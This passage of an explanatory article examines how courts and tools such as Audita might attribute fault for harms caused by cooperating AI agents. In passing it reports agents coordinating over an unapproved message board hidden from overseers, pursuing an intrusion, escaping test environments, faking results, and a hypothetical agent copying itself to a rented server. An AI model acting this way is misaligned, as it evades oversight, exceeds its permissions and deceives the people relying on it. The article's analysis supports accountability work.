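In 95% to 98% of the failures, a solver made a mistake and the aggregator failed to do what would have prevented the bad result. The researchers had expected few failures to have shared causes like this.

The paper also reports a test on simulated robot accidents, built for the study from the kinds of events in 42 public accident records. Audita scored every accident perfectly. In 300 simulated cases where nobody was at fault, it blamed no one, while language models always blamed someone, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer. Lawyers should therefore be wary of giving a log to a chatbot and asking who caused the accident.

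The comparison with other methods favors Audita because the researchers calculated the true scores using the same formal definition that Audita uses. A method that names a single culprit cannot do well on that measure when responsibility is shared. The accidents were also simple. Computing time doubles with each additional candidate cause, and Audita can handle about eight in one second. If the doubling continues, it could handle only about 24 in a day, far fewer than the steps in many agents' tasks.

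Whether a breach is found depends heavily on who writes the duties. When the researchers changed the standard but not the causal facts, who was found culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. An operator could protect itself by registering very few duties. In a negligence case, the judge or jury would set the standard of care instead, and a strict product liability claim would depend on whether the agent was defective.

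### Audita's three assumptions

The first is that someone can rerun the whole system exactly. This requires the same model weights, settings and software, on a server running nothing else. Many companies rent access to a model on the developer's busy servers, where the same input can give different outputs. For these hosted models, Audita repeats the run many times and estimates how much removing the suspected cause reduces the risk. It also reports how closely the reruns followed the original events.

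On a long task, a rerun may not match the original run well. If each step has a 1% chance of going differently, a rerun of 300 steps has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of following the original path throughout. Experts could restart from a point shortly before the harm, but only if someone saved the system's state at that point.

Audita also assumes that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination elsewhere, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility on average, though it did not wrongly assign responsibility to any agent. The OpenAI agents communicated this way, through a message board that nobody had approved. When OpenAI's staff rebuilt the affected system in July, they accidentally cleared the board, so investigators had to use other records, such as the models' written reasoning, to work out what happened before then.

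Audita assumes that nobody has stolen the agents' keys, but it allows for a malicious insider with a valid key. Such an insider can make an innocent agent a but-for cause of harm. Suppose a hostile agent orders the machine to destroy the batch only if the stock agent sends its routine nightly report. Without the report, the batch would have survived. In 600 tests of such attacks, the innocent agent always became a cause, but Audita never found it culpable, because it had broken no duty. A court would reach the same result in negligence, which requires a breach of duty as well as causation.

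### Causal maps, agent names and incident records

Audita is of little use unless the companies involved installed it before the accident. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a method that works with whatever evidence exists afterwards. The method uses the way an AI system pursues goals as a substitute for intent, the way it makes predictions as a substitute for foresight, and its safety design as a substitute for the standard of care. An Operational Agency Graph then maps how the people, companies and AI systems affected one another, to help a court trace fault back to the humans.

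In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. They argue that the user's request is too general to make him liable, and that the developer can point to the software's many lawful uses. The gap they describe exists for wrongs that require knowledge or a deliberate act, such as LASST's hacking claim. It is much smaller in negligence, where the question is only whether someone took reasonable care.

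The substitutes also have limits. The OpenAI agents' extreme persistence in pursuing their tasks is poor evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended an intrusion. A graph only organizes the causal claims, so somebody still has to prove each link. Audita's replay can supply some of that proof if the companies kept the necessary records, so the two methods could be used together.

Others have proposed ways to make agents traceable. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues recommended agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed credentials that show who authorized an agent and what it may do. On November 10, 2026, the Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service, a project to verify who is behind an agent, much as existing systems do for websites.

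A verified name would help most when an unknown agent causes the harm. The wholesaler already knows who supplied its agents, but needs to know what each of them did. Lopez points out that names don't help if an agent has no owner, as when it has copied itself to a rented server and pays its own bills. Lopez knows of no documented case of such an agent, but thinks current technology would allow one.

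According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. They could then repeat the July tests in a properly sealed environment with OpenAI's monitoring switched on, to see how early the monitoring raises an alarm.
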